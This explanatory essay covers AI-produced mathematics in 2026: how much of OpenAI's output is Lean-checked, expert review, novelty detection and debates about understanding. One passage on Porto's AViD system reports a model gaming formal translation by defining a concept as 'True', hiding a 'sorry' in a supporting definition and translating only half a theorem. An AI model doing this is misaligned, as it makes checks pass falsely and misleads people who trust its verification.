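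Some papers will be hard to check even for willing experts. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* relays an account by Melissa Lee in The Conversation. Lee's senior colleague found a paper on a problem that had long interested him, but the text was so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and the reply described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit.

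That verdict is weak evidence against the result, because the model was judging work by a stronger system and model graders also reject correct mathematics. But it shows that a mathematician who asks a model grader for help may have to check the grader's verdict too.

Occasionally a later proof establishes a theorem whose first proof may be wrong. One of the October papers claims to prove that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Levent Alpöge's machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis implies this, so the theorem holds even if OpenAI's argument for it is wrong.

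### What happens when experts do the checking

Earlier in the year, a single AI proof could still get the attention of a group of experts. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In a large square grid of n points with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. If the spacing is 1/5 instead, each point far enough from the edge has twelve others at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight diagonal directions to the usual four, and the total rises to about 6n. Other spacings give even more pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat grids of this sort by much, but OpenAI's model showed that he was wrong.

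Mathematicians read the proof and improved it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the experts thought the result would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the AI's work. Thomas Bloom wrote that people still had a vital role in "discussing, digesting, and improving this proof". By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the disproof had inspired further work in both fields.

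This seems to have worked well for one famous problem. For 372 families of results, it would need hundreds of such groups.

OpenAI tried a different arrangement for its work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the standard account of electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems requires proving both that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part.

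Woit (2026), in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, quotes OpenAI's timetable. The company's models finished a natural-language proof on September 9, but OpenAI held it back because it was long and complex. The Lean formalization was ready 37 days later, on October 16. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 and gave the material to five physicists: David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

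The Hindustan Times reported that the committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. On November 10, the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof.

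The five experts compared the formal statement with the problem, which is the human part of this kind of supervision, and let Lean check the proof. They finished about two weeks after the announcement. If they had tried to referee 1,147 pages, they might have needed years, as the Kepler panel did.

The committee has since released the prose proof too, after complaints about secrecy. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit writes that the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose. He calls the assessments of two related results, on the strong nuclear force and on a proposed unified theory, highly incomplete.

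Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a severe critic of the whole project, makes one objection that is easy to check. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes existence proofs by compactness unless they also establish further properties of the result. A compactness argument takes a sequence of approximations and shows that some of them must settle toward a limit, but it may establish little about that limit. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has parts that settle on 1 and parts that settle on −1. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

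Edward Witten, who helped write that description, told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone". Both men could be right, because a proof can be a milestone without meeting the terms of the prize. Lean cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the formal theorem and still disagree about how much of the prize problem it answers.

### Is the uncovered share shrinking?

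OpenAI's releases in 2026 do not show a steady rise in coverage:

| Month | Result | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit-distance conjecture | Experts read the proof |
| August | Ten long-standing problems | Lean proofs for all ten |
| September | Navier–Stokes | Lean proof of the main theorem |
| October 6 | 722 papers | Main theorem stated in Lean for about 35–40% |
| October 26 | Yang–Mills existence | Lean proof, with five physicists checking what it proves |

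The August release is the most useful comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that it consisted of a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs with no `sorry`. Two months later, OpenAI had Lean statements for about 25 times as many main theorems, but the number of results had grown by a factor of 37 counting families, or 72 counting papers. The share of results covered fell from 100% to well under half, even as formalization sped up.

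The share of new mathematics that is machine-checked therefore depends on how fast AI systems produce new results as well as how fast they formalize them. If a model can find a result with three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, formalizing it may well take more work than finding it.

Known formalization times range from 17 hours for Navier–Stokes to as much as 37 days for Yang–Mills. About 450 of the October papers lack a main theorem in Lean. If OpenAI worked on ten at a time, finishing them would take about a month at 17 hours each, or four and a half years at 37 days each. Most are presumably easier than either Navier–Stokes or Yang–Mills, and OpenAI could work on more than ten at once, so months seem more plausible than years for most of them.

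Dan Roberts, who leads research at OpenAI, has said that the company will keep adding formalizations to the repository. OpenAI could also wait to publish each paper until its Lean proof is complete, as it did with Yang–Mills. Part of the gap in October existed because the company chose to publish papers before their Lean proofs were complete.

Public test results support some optimism. Lean's leaderboard for difficult formalization problems lists 264 as solved by Axiom's prover. But the organisers choose problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, and they prefer theorems with a known proof. A new result in a field that Mathlib hardly covers is harder to formalize because someone must first build the definitions and basic theory, as with the Hodge conjecture.

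### Formalizing one's own papers

People still produce most new mathematics, and have started to use the same tools. In February 2026 the mathematician Jaume de Dios Pont suggested to Mitchell Taylor that language models might now be able to formalize their joint papers in Lean. Within a month they had formalized two. Taylor writes that more than a dozen colleagues have since verified their own papers.

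Taylor had taken a Lean course in autumn 2025, where he missed several lectures and thinks he was probably the worst student. Roughly ten hours of classes were still enough for him to check later that his papers had been formalized correctly. An AI model writes the code, so a mathematician mainly needs to learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write it.

When he wants a quick check that a theorem is correct, he lets the model write the Lean code with little input. To explore the structure of a proof or a field, he guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model. He has also published detailed instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

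Taylor's group also uses Lean before a paper is finished. Taylor explains that a paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically divides into five or six largely separate parts, all of which have to work in the end. If each of six parts has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Once Lean has checked a part, the authors can build on it with much less risk and try something bolder in the next one.

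The group also ran into the gaps in Mathlib and filled one of them. Its members work partly on Banach lattices, which are spaces of functions or similar objects where one can measure an object's size and compare two objects to see which is larger. David Muñoz-Lahoz started a shared Lean library for the subject and built its core theory within two months. Others in the field can now state and prove new results without starting from scratch. A small field with one enthusiastic organiser may catch up quite quickly this way, but fields with much deeper foundations, such as the algebraic geometry behind the Hodge conjecture, have further to go.

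A dozen or so authors is still a tiny fraction of working mathematicians. Taylor says that formalizing a paper in February was far from trivial and produced extremely poor code, but that by November it was much easier and the code was much better. His experience suggests that the barrier is now mostly knowledge and access to a good model, both of which can spread fast.

### From checking to cleaning

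Terence Tao has seen a similar change in his project to formalize analytic number theory, which uses the methods of calculus to study prime numbers and other questions about whole numbers. Formalization tasks that used to take weeks began to take hours, and reading and organizing the output became the new limit.

Lukas Liehr, in Taylor's group, had never used Lean before March 2026. By November he had produced several million lines, probably more than all of Mathlib. Nobody could review his code to Mathlib's standard as fast as he produces it. This hardly matters for checking that a theorem is true, because the kernel checks every line, but it matters to people who want to build on the code, since they need definitions that fit together and theorems general enough to reuse.

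The papers need similar work. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

Auditing the formal statements will also take time, and a few difficult ones could account for most of it. Suppose specialists want to check 250 of OpenAI's statements. If 225 use familiar definitions and take an hour each, checking them takes about 28 working days. If each of the other 25 rests on as much new code as Axiom's classification of finite simple groups and takes about 14 working days, those 25 add 350 days, more than 90% of the total.

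The predictions that coverage will be complete within months and that people will move from checking to cleaning up do not really conflict. In fields that Mathlib covers well, AI companies could probably formalize nearly every main theorem they announce within months, if they delayed announcing the others until those were formalized. Fields whose definitions are not yet in Mathlib will take longer. In both cases, people would spend less time looking for mistakes in proofs and more time reading statements, organising code and rewriting papers.

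Formal checking can also help people decide which papers to spend that time on. Woit, who is scornful of OpenAI's physics, says that if an AI-written mathematics paper has a Lean proof of something new and important, it may be worth digging through the unreadable text. A mathematician with 722 papers to read could reasonably start with those whose main theorem Lean has checked, and leave the others until OpenAI has formalized them.

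## Who judges which results are worth proving and understanding?

Lean's kernel does not distinguish a good theorem from a pointless one. Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems, and joining any two of them with "and" makes another theorem, whose proof just cites both:

```lean
theorem pointless : P ∧ Q := ⟨proof_of_P, proof_of_Q⟩
```

There are about 36 billion such pairs (270,000 × 269,999 / 2). Lean would accept all of them. Hardly any are in Mathlib, and nobody would want to read them. Pairing the new theorems gives a far larger batch, and this can be repeated without end.

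Lean also accepts "junk" theorems, which follow from its conventions and mean little outside it. For example, Mathlib defines division by zero as zero, so Lean certifies that 1/0 = 0. Vaishnavi Sundararajan cited junk theorems when she told The Indian Express that a Lean proof is not a final stamp of approval.

Somebody has to choose which theorems deserve attention. Besides correctness, a referee considers whether a result is important and new, and whether its proof explains anything. Reviewers of a shared library such as Mathlib also consider whether other people can build on the code.

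| Judgement | Best available test | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Whether other mathematicians come to use the result | Years, sometimes centuries |
| Novelty | A search of theorem indexes, plus an expert's memory | Minutes for a search, which may miss older work |
| Explanatory value | Whether readers can restate the argument and use it elsewhere | Days for a short proof, perhaps years for a long one |
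| Fitness for a library | Automatic checks, then human review | Minutes or hours for the checks, often weeks or months for the review |

### Importance

People had judged the importance of the best-known AI results of 2026 long before any model proved them. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Erdős asked about unit distances in 1946. OpenAI's October release also started from a list of problems. According to Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng vì sợ AI*, the company's model solved about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it tried. An AI system that works through such a list relies on the judgement of the people who posed the problems.

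The main test of a theorem that nobody asked for is whether other mathematicians eventually use it. In 1640 Fermat stated a fact about remainders that became part of the RSA encryption system in 1977. A good idea can look worse than the alternatives at first. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview about how scientists make discoveries, discusses Copernicus, whose model of circular orbits around the sun initially gave worse predictions than the older theory.

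Tao told the same interviewer that for strategies and conjectures, mathematicians still rely on "human experts and the test of time". Leonardo de Moura quotes this in his lecture slides, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), and replies that Lean automates the validation. Lean can validate proofs, but a conjecture has no proof yet for it to check.

In Lean, ranking results by how often later theorems use them mostly picks out the machinery that every proof needs, so the ranking is a limited guide to which results are worth proving. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, cites an analysis of Mathlib that covers 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links between them. The second most cited item, with 69,580 uses, is the rule that every object equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a staple of number theory courses, is not in the top hundred.

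### Novelty

Even if a search engine finds no earlier version of a statement, the statement may add nothing to what mathematicians know. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volumes at each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample F in three dimensions on July 19, 2026.

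Anyone can turn F into a four-dimensional counterexample by adding a fourth coordinate and leaving it alone:

(x, y, z, w) ↦ (F(x, y, z), w).

The determinant stays the same, and the new map has no polynomial inverse because F has none. A search for earlier four-dimensional counterexamples would have found nothing, but a referee would immediately see that this one adds nothing to Alpöge's. Porto reports that families of higher-dimensional counterexamples were circulating within days, and that it takes a lot of work to determine by hand who established what.

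Ayrton Porto built a system called AViD Journal to automate that work. It takes a paper and processes each theorem in four steps:

1. A model translates the statement into Lean.
2. Six of Lean's automatic tactics try to prove it. If one succeeds within its time limit of 10 or 30 seconds, the system labels the theorem trivial.
3. The system searches Mathlib for the theorem.
4. If that finds nothing, it searches two indexes, which hold 9.2 million and 8.07 million statements from papers and textbooks. Another model decides whether an earlier statement is equivalent to the new one, more general or more special.

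Porto tested the system on papers withdrawn because someone else had already proved the results. The detailed test used five of these and five comparison papers from the same fields and years. Seven translations compiled, and Porto judged four of them faithful. All four came from withdrawn papers, and the system identified none of them as duplicates.

The problem was gaps in the indexes. One of the four papers repeated a result that Hardy and Littlewood had proved around 1928. In a larger set of 26 withdrawn papers, twelve authors had named the earlier work, and Porto searched for all twelve works by name. Neither index contained any of them, so a better matching method would not have helped. People who unknowingly repeat a result tend to repeat an old one, and the indexes cover old results worst.

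Translation caused trouble too. Porto began by accepting any file that compiled. Each time Porto tightened the rule, a different failure got through:

1. **Empty files.** All five files in the first run were empty, and an empty file compiles.
2. **Placeholder definitions.** A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 shows that 6 is one. The model defined "congruent number" as `True`, which makes every number congruent.
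3. **A missing theorem.** After Porto told the model not to trivialize definitions, it defined congruent numbers correctly but left out the theorem about them.
4. **A hidden `sorry`.** The model put the placeholder inside a supporting definition, where a check of the theorem itself does not see it.
5. **Half a theorem.** The paper claimed that one condition holds exactly when another does, and the translation covered only one direction.

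These mistakes can also lead to wrong judgments about novelty. A placeholder can make a new theorem look trivial, and if only half of a new theorem is translated, that half may already be known. The system's only match with earlier literature was for the half-translated paper, so Porto does not count it as clean evidence.

Ten papers are far too few to give reliable rates, and Porto had chosen the translation model because it performed well on the same five withdrawn papers. Newer models translate better, as the textbook tests showed, but they would still need an index that contains the old results.

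A known theorem can also have a new proof. To measure this, Porto compares the library results that two proofs use:

distance = 1 − (results both use) / (results either uses).

Two proofs that √2 is irrational use 18 results between them and share 5, so their distance is 1 − 5/18 ≈ 0.72. Porto treats anything above 0.5 as a different proof. But Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, which rest on different ideas, scored exactly 0.5, too low to count as different. The Lean versions of both simply called the same Mathlib theorem. Because the measure compares code, proofs based on different ideas can score as similar.

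Human judges notice other kinds of borrowing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a February 2026 challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions. According to Porto, judges in the second round found several solutions that followed a published proof line by line, including its notation, without citing it. Lean would accept a proof like that, and the problem it solves may well be new.

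### Explanatory value

A correct proof can leave its readers little wiser. The first n odd numbers add up to n², and Lean accepts this proof:

```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

A picture explains more. Adding an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots along two sides of an n × n square of dots enlarges it to the next size. The odd numbers are the sizes of these borders. Someone who has seen the picture can also work out that enlarging an n × n × n cube takes 3n² + 3n + 1 dots.

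Timothy Gowers, the Fields medallist who marked AlphaProof's solutions, explored those numbers when he was about 11. He wanted to show that none of them is itself a cube, which is a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem. He recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he tried taking differences repeatedly:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
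- differences again: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

Taking repeated differences of fourth powers also leads to a constant, 24, and for nth powers the constant is n!. Gowers never proved Fermat's theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he later studied them because he had seen this pattern.

De Toffoli and Duede, two philosophers who study how mathematicians work, distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof shows people why the theorem is true, in ideas they can pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result an answer, and say it is not yet clear that it is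 a solution.

Most mathematicians would probably say that a problem with a valid proof is solved, so this dispute is partly about words. But the distinction also applies to human mathematicians. The topologist William Thurston had deep insights about three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs of one major theorem. Two critics, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, warned in 1993 that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

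Tao calls the work of turning a correct proof into one that people understand "digestion". A computer can check the Jacobian counterexample in seconds, and Tao published a digestion of it two days after the announcement. Longer proofs are harder to digest. Kiến Thức reports that AI has solved about a dozen problems in Tao's own field whose proofs he has not had time to read in full.

No automatic test can establish that a proof has been digested. The closest test is whether a reader can explain the proof to someone else or adapt it to a new problem. Mathematicians also get less academic career credit for digesting proofs than for proving theorems. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes giving original "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that new proofs have received. This would encourage digestion, but referees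 would then have to judge the explanations too.

### Solving problems as a proxy

In a public lecture at Caltech in October 2026, Tao argued that mathematicians had long worked under "proof scarcity" (Tao, 2026, *Math 2.0*). Solving an open problem was rare and took great expertise, so a solution was a good sign that somebody had learned something. Universities and journals came to reward solutions for this reason.

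Tao thinks solving problems was a reasonable proxy for the health of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but no longer is. AI laboratories made mathematics a priority because proofs are easy to digitize, there is a large literature to learn from, and people or software can verify the results objectively. Proofs are becoming abundant as a result, and he considers further "blind optimization" of the proxy actively harmful. He compares open problems to lighthouses that guide exploration, and thinks reaching them too fast cuts the exploration short.

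If Tao is right, the success of machine checking has helped cause the problem. Training models on whether Lean accepts their proofs rewards only correctness, so people receive more results whose importance and meaning they still have to work out.

In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) raised related concerns that researchers will choose questions because AI can handle them, and that experts' views of what matters will count for less. It also calls for proper evaluation before publicity. Its recommendations include asking for human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated work, and for formal verification where appropriate. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

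Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a sharper statement. Tao (2026) presents it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* as the outcome of a week's discussion. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes the medallists calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They wrote that the processes that produce understanding "invariably take time and are based on human interaction".

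According to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, 25 Fields medallists argue that the solution of a famous problem used to signal new ideas, which others then studied over a long period. They fear that faster production of results will interfere with this. Vanguardia's *Alertan 25 ganadores de la Medalla Fields del choque entre la IA* lists the tasks they expect to become harder: checking results, identifying new methods, connecting them with earlier work and absorbing them into the field. Lean helps with checking results. The medallists still think AI can improve research.

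*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces the main idea to a 1994 essay by Thurston, which predates the AI systems. Thurston thought it was better to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding than how they prove theorems. He mentioned people who get a computer, print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

Gowers agreed with much of the medallists' statement but did not sign it. In his view, some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding because they need it to solve problems. He writes that mathematicians fall along a spectrum between the two, and that he does not want to suggest that a large fraction of them, himself included, have the wrong temperament. His view weakens the claim that understanding is the one true goal, but it does not make AI proofs more useful to the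 second group, who also need ideas for the next problem.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups each changed what mathematicians accept. He writes that interpreting an AI proof may take a "village" of mathematicians, but that some human proofs have needed one too. The comparison is fair for a single long proof, but less so for the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in one day, because the classification took decades.

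### Using a theorem that nobody understands

Mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Many papers rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof hardly anyone has read in full. A Lean proof makes it safer to use a theorem this way, and anyone who trusts the checkers can now build on the Riemann Hypothesis without understanding why it holds.

People can check a proof before they fully understand it. De Moura gives the example of a theorem by Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, who had "some small lingering doubts" about his own proof. In 2020 Scholze challenged Lean's users to formalize it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so and simplified the proof, though de Moura says they did not fully understand it. Scholze described Lean as an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

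Scholze still insists on human understanding. He signed the medallists' statement, and in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* he says he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. Lean helped him with a proof that started from his own ideas, which is different from receiving a million lines about somebody else's problem.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, has a more basic objection. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". A proof traditionally involves a prover, who makes a claim, and a sceptic, who resists until the argument compels agreement. Lean fills the sceptic's role very well, but a mathematician who fills it also learns from doing so. Anyone who tries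 to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can't, but wouldn't learn the reason from reading a certificate.

Friedman is right that accepting a Lean check involves trust, but so does accepting a journal's review, and a Lean check is easier to repeat. His point about learning is stronger, because no number of extra checkers will teach a reader why a theorem is true.

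AI systems may be able to do some of the teaching. De Moura describes Claude proving in Lean that there are infinitely many primes, inventing the supporting definitions itself, and then explaining the strategy in ordinary language. He adds that a reader can click on any definition in a Lean proof and trace what depends on it, which is hard to do on paper. He concludes that comprehension is the real bottleneck in mathematics.

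These examples are encouraging, but textbooks already explain why there are infinitely many primes. Explaining a new proof of several million lines is much harder, and the kernel cannot check the explanation. As the Navier–Stokes manuscript showed, the prose can differ from the Lean proof in places that take experts weeks to find. A reader can test an explanation by trying to use it, but this also takes human time.

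Outside mathematics, it may be enough that a result works. The economist Filipe Campante argues that people would then need experts to test whether it does, as they do with new drugs. Kiến Thức adds that a correct but poorly understood result can lead to bad decisions in designing chips or running a power grid. For example, an engineer may apply a correct theorem about an idealized grid to a grid it doesn't fit if they don't know where its assumptions matter.

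### What Mathlib admits

Mathlib's reviewers face a practical version of the same choice. When a contributor proposes a change, automatic checks compile the library and look for common faults, such as missing documentation. Reviewers then read the code and suggest improvements, and a maintainer has to approve it. The kernel has already accepted the proofs by then, so most of the discussion is about definitions, generality, names and whether the library already contains something similar.

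The definition of `even` from earlier in this reference is correct but would not get in. It applies only to natural numbers, so someone working with integers would have to start again. Mathlib's own version covers anything that has addition:

```lean
def Even {α : Type*} [Add α] (a : α) : Prop :=
  ∃ r, a = r + r
```

With this definition, one theorem about sums of even elements applies to natural numbers, integers, polynomials and many other objects. Choosing it took some foresight about what other people would want to do. A prover with a single goal has little reason to look for a general definition, because a narrow one is often enough to finish the proof.

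Size is the other obstacle. Mathlib began in 2017 and had about 2.2 million lines by May 2026, an average of roughly 245,000 new lines a year. At that rate, reviewers would need 53 years to admit the 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib has grown faster in recent years, but even at three times the average rate, admitting the proof would take nearly 18 years.

Reviewers would not want most of the lines in a large AI-written proof. Much of it consists of steps that matter only for that proof, and some will duplicate what Mathlib already has. Somebody has to find and rewrite the useful part, which is a smaller set of definitions and general theorems.

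Whatever enters the library also needs maintenance. De Moura quotes Tao on a project whose team improved a constant from 12 to 11. When they changed the main theorem, about 90% of the code still worked. That is impressive for a few thousand lines, but if a change broke a tenth of a 13-million-line proof, 1.3 million lines would need repair.

AI can do much of this work. De Moura reports that Claude Code changed more than 10,000 lines across Mathlib in one reorganization, and that a single call to `grind`, a recent tactic, replaced 40 lines of one proof. Shortening proofs is a good task for AI because Lean can confirm that the new version still works, but it can't check whether a definition is the one other people will need.

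The number of such decisions may be manageable. De Moura estimates that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research. This seems optimistic, since one modern object, the perfectoid space, once took more than 3,000. But experts could realistically review even several thousand definitions, unlike 13 million lines.

### Can a model learn what is interesting?

Some AI systems already propose theorems as well as prove them. Porto describes LeanConjecturer, a 2025 system that generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of existing Lean code. It filtered them by searching Mathlib for a theorem that settles the conjecture and by trying to prove it with an automatic tactic. Of the conjectures, 3,776 (31%) were well-formed and non-trivial.

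Those filters remove the most obvious rubbish, but they do not test whether a result is interesting. Most of the 36 billion pairs mentioned at the start of this section would probably pass both filters if both theorems in the pair were hard enough. At ten minutes each, an expert would need about 79 eight-hour days to look through the 3,776 conjectures from one experiment.

Another system, COMPOSE, is designed to predict which theorems people will prove next, using citations between papers and links between theorems in Mathlib. A researcher can test it by training it on papers up to a certain date and checking whether mathematicians later prove the theorems it predicts. Success would show that a model can predict what mathematicians will do. This is a useful part of judging which results are interesting, though fashionable results are not always important.

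AI might learn to judge which results are interesting in the same way it learned to prove theorems, without insights into how people do it. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models then learned to prove interesting theorems without those insights, and faster than the group had expected. Large projects are now working on parts of the problem of judging interest. The Indian Express reports that a Chinese alliance of eight institutions, launched in October 2026, includes conjecture generation among its aims and hopes to involve over 1,000 scientists.

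The main difficulty is finding a training signal. Lean can check a short proof in seconds, but a theorem's importance may take decades to become clear. Tao also notes that AI still performs far worse on tasks that are subjective or have little data. A developer could ask mathematicians to rate conjectures, but then human graders would again limit the training, and the model could learn to write conjectures that merely sound deep.

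A model's predictions about which topics will attract interest can also be self-fulfilling. If researchers and funders follow its recommendations, the recommended topics will attract more papers and citations, and the predictions will seem to have been right. To find out whether the recommendations were good, some people would have to keep choosing problems without the model.

For now, experts judge which results are worth proving and understanding, and AI may increase the demand for these experts. In an experiment by Campante and his colleagues, readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* who had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones trusted the news less afterward, including the *Süddeutsche* itself. Yet they visited its website more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions, because a fairly reliable source had become more valuable to them. Campante expects mathematicians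 who can explain what AI has produced to become more valuable in the same way.

The comparison is imperfect because newspaper readers pay for the service, while referees mostly work for nothing. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Journals organise much of the work of judging which results are important and new. If they collapse, mathematicians will need another way to divide up that work and someone to pay for it.
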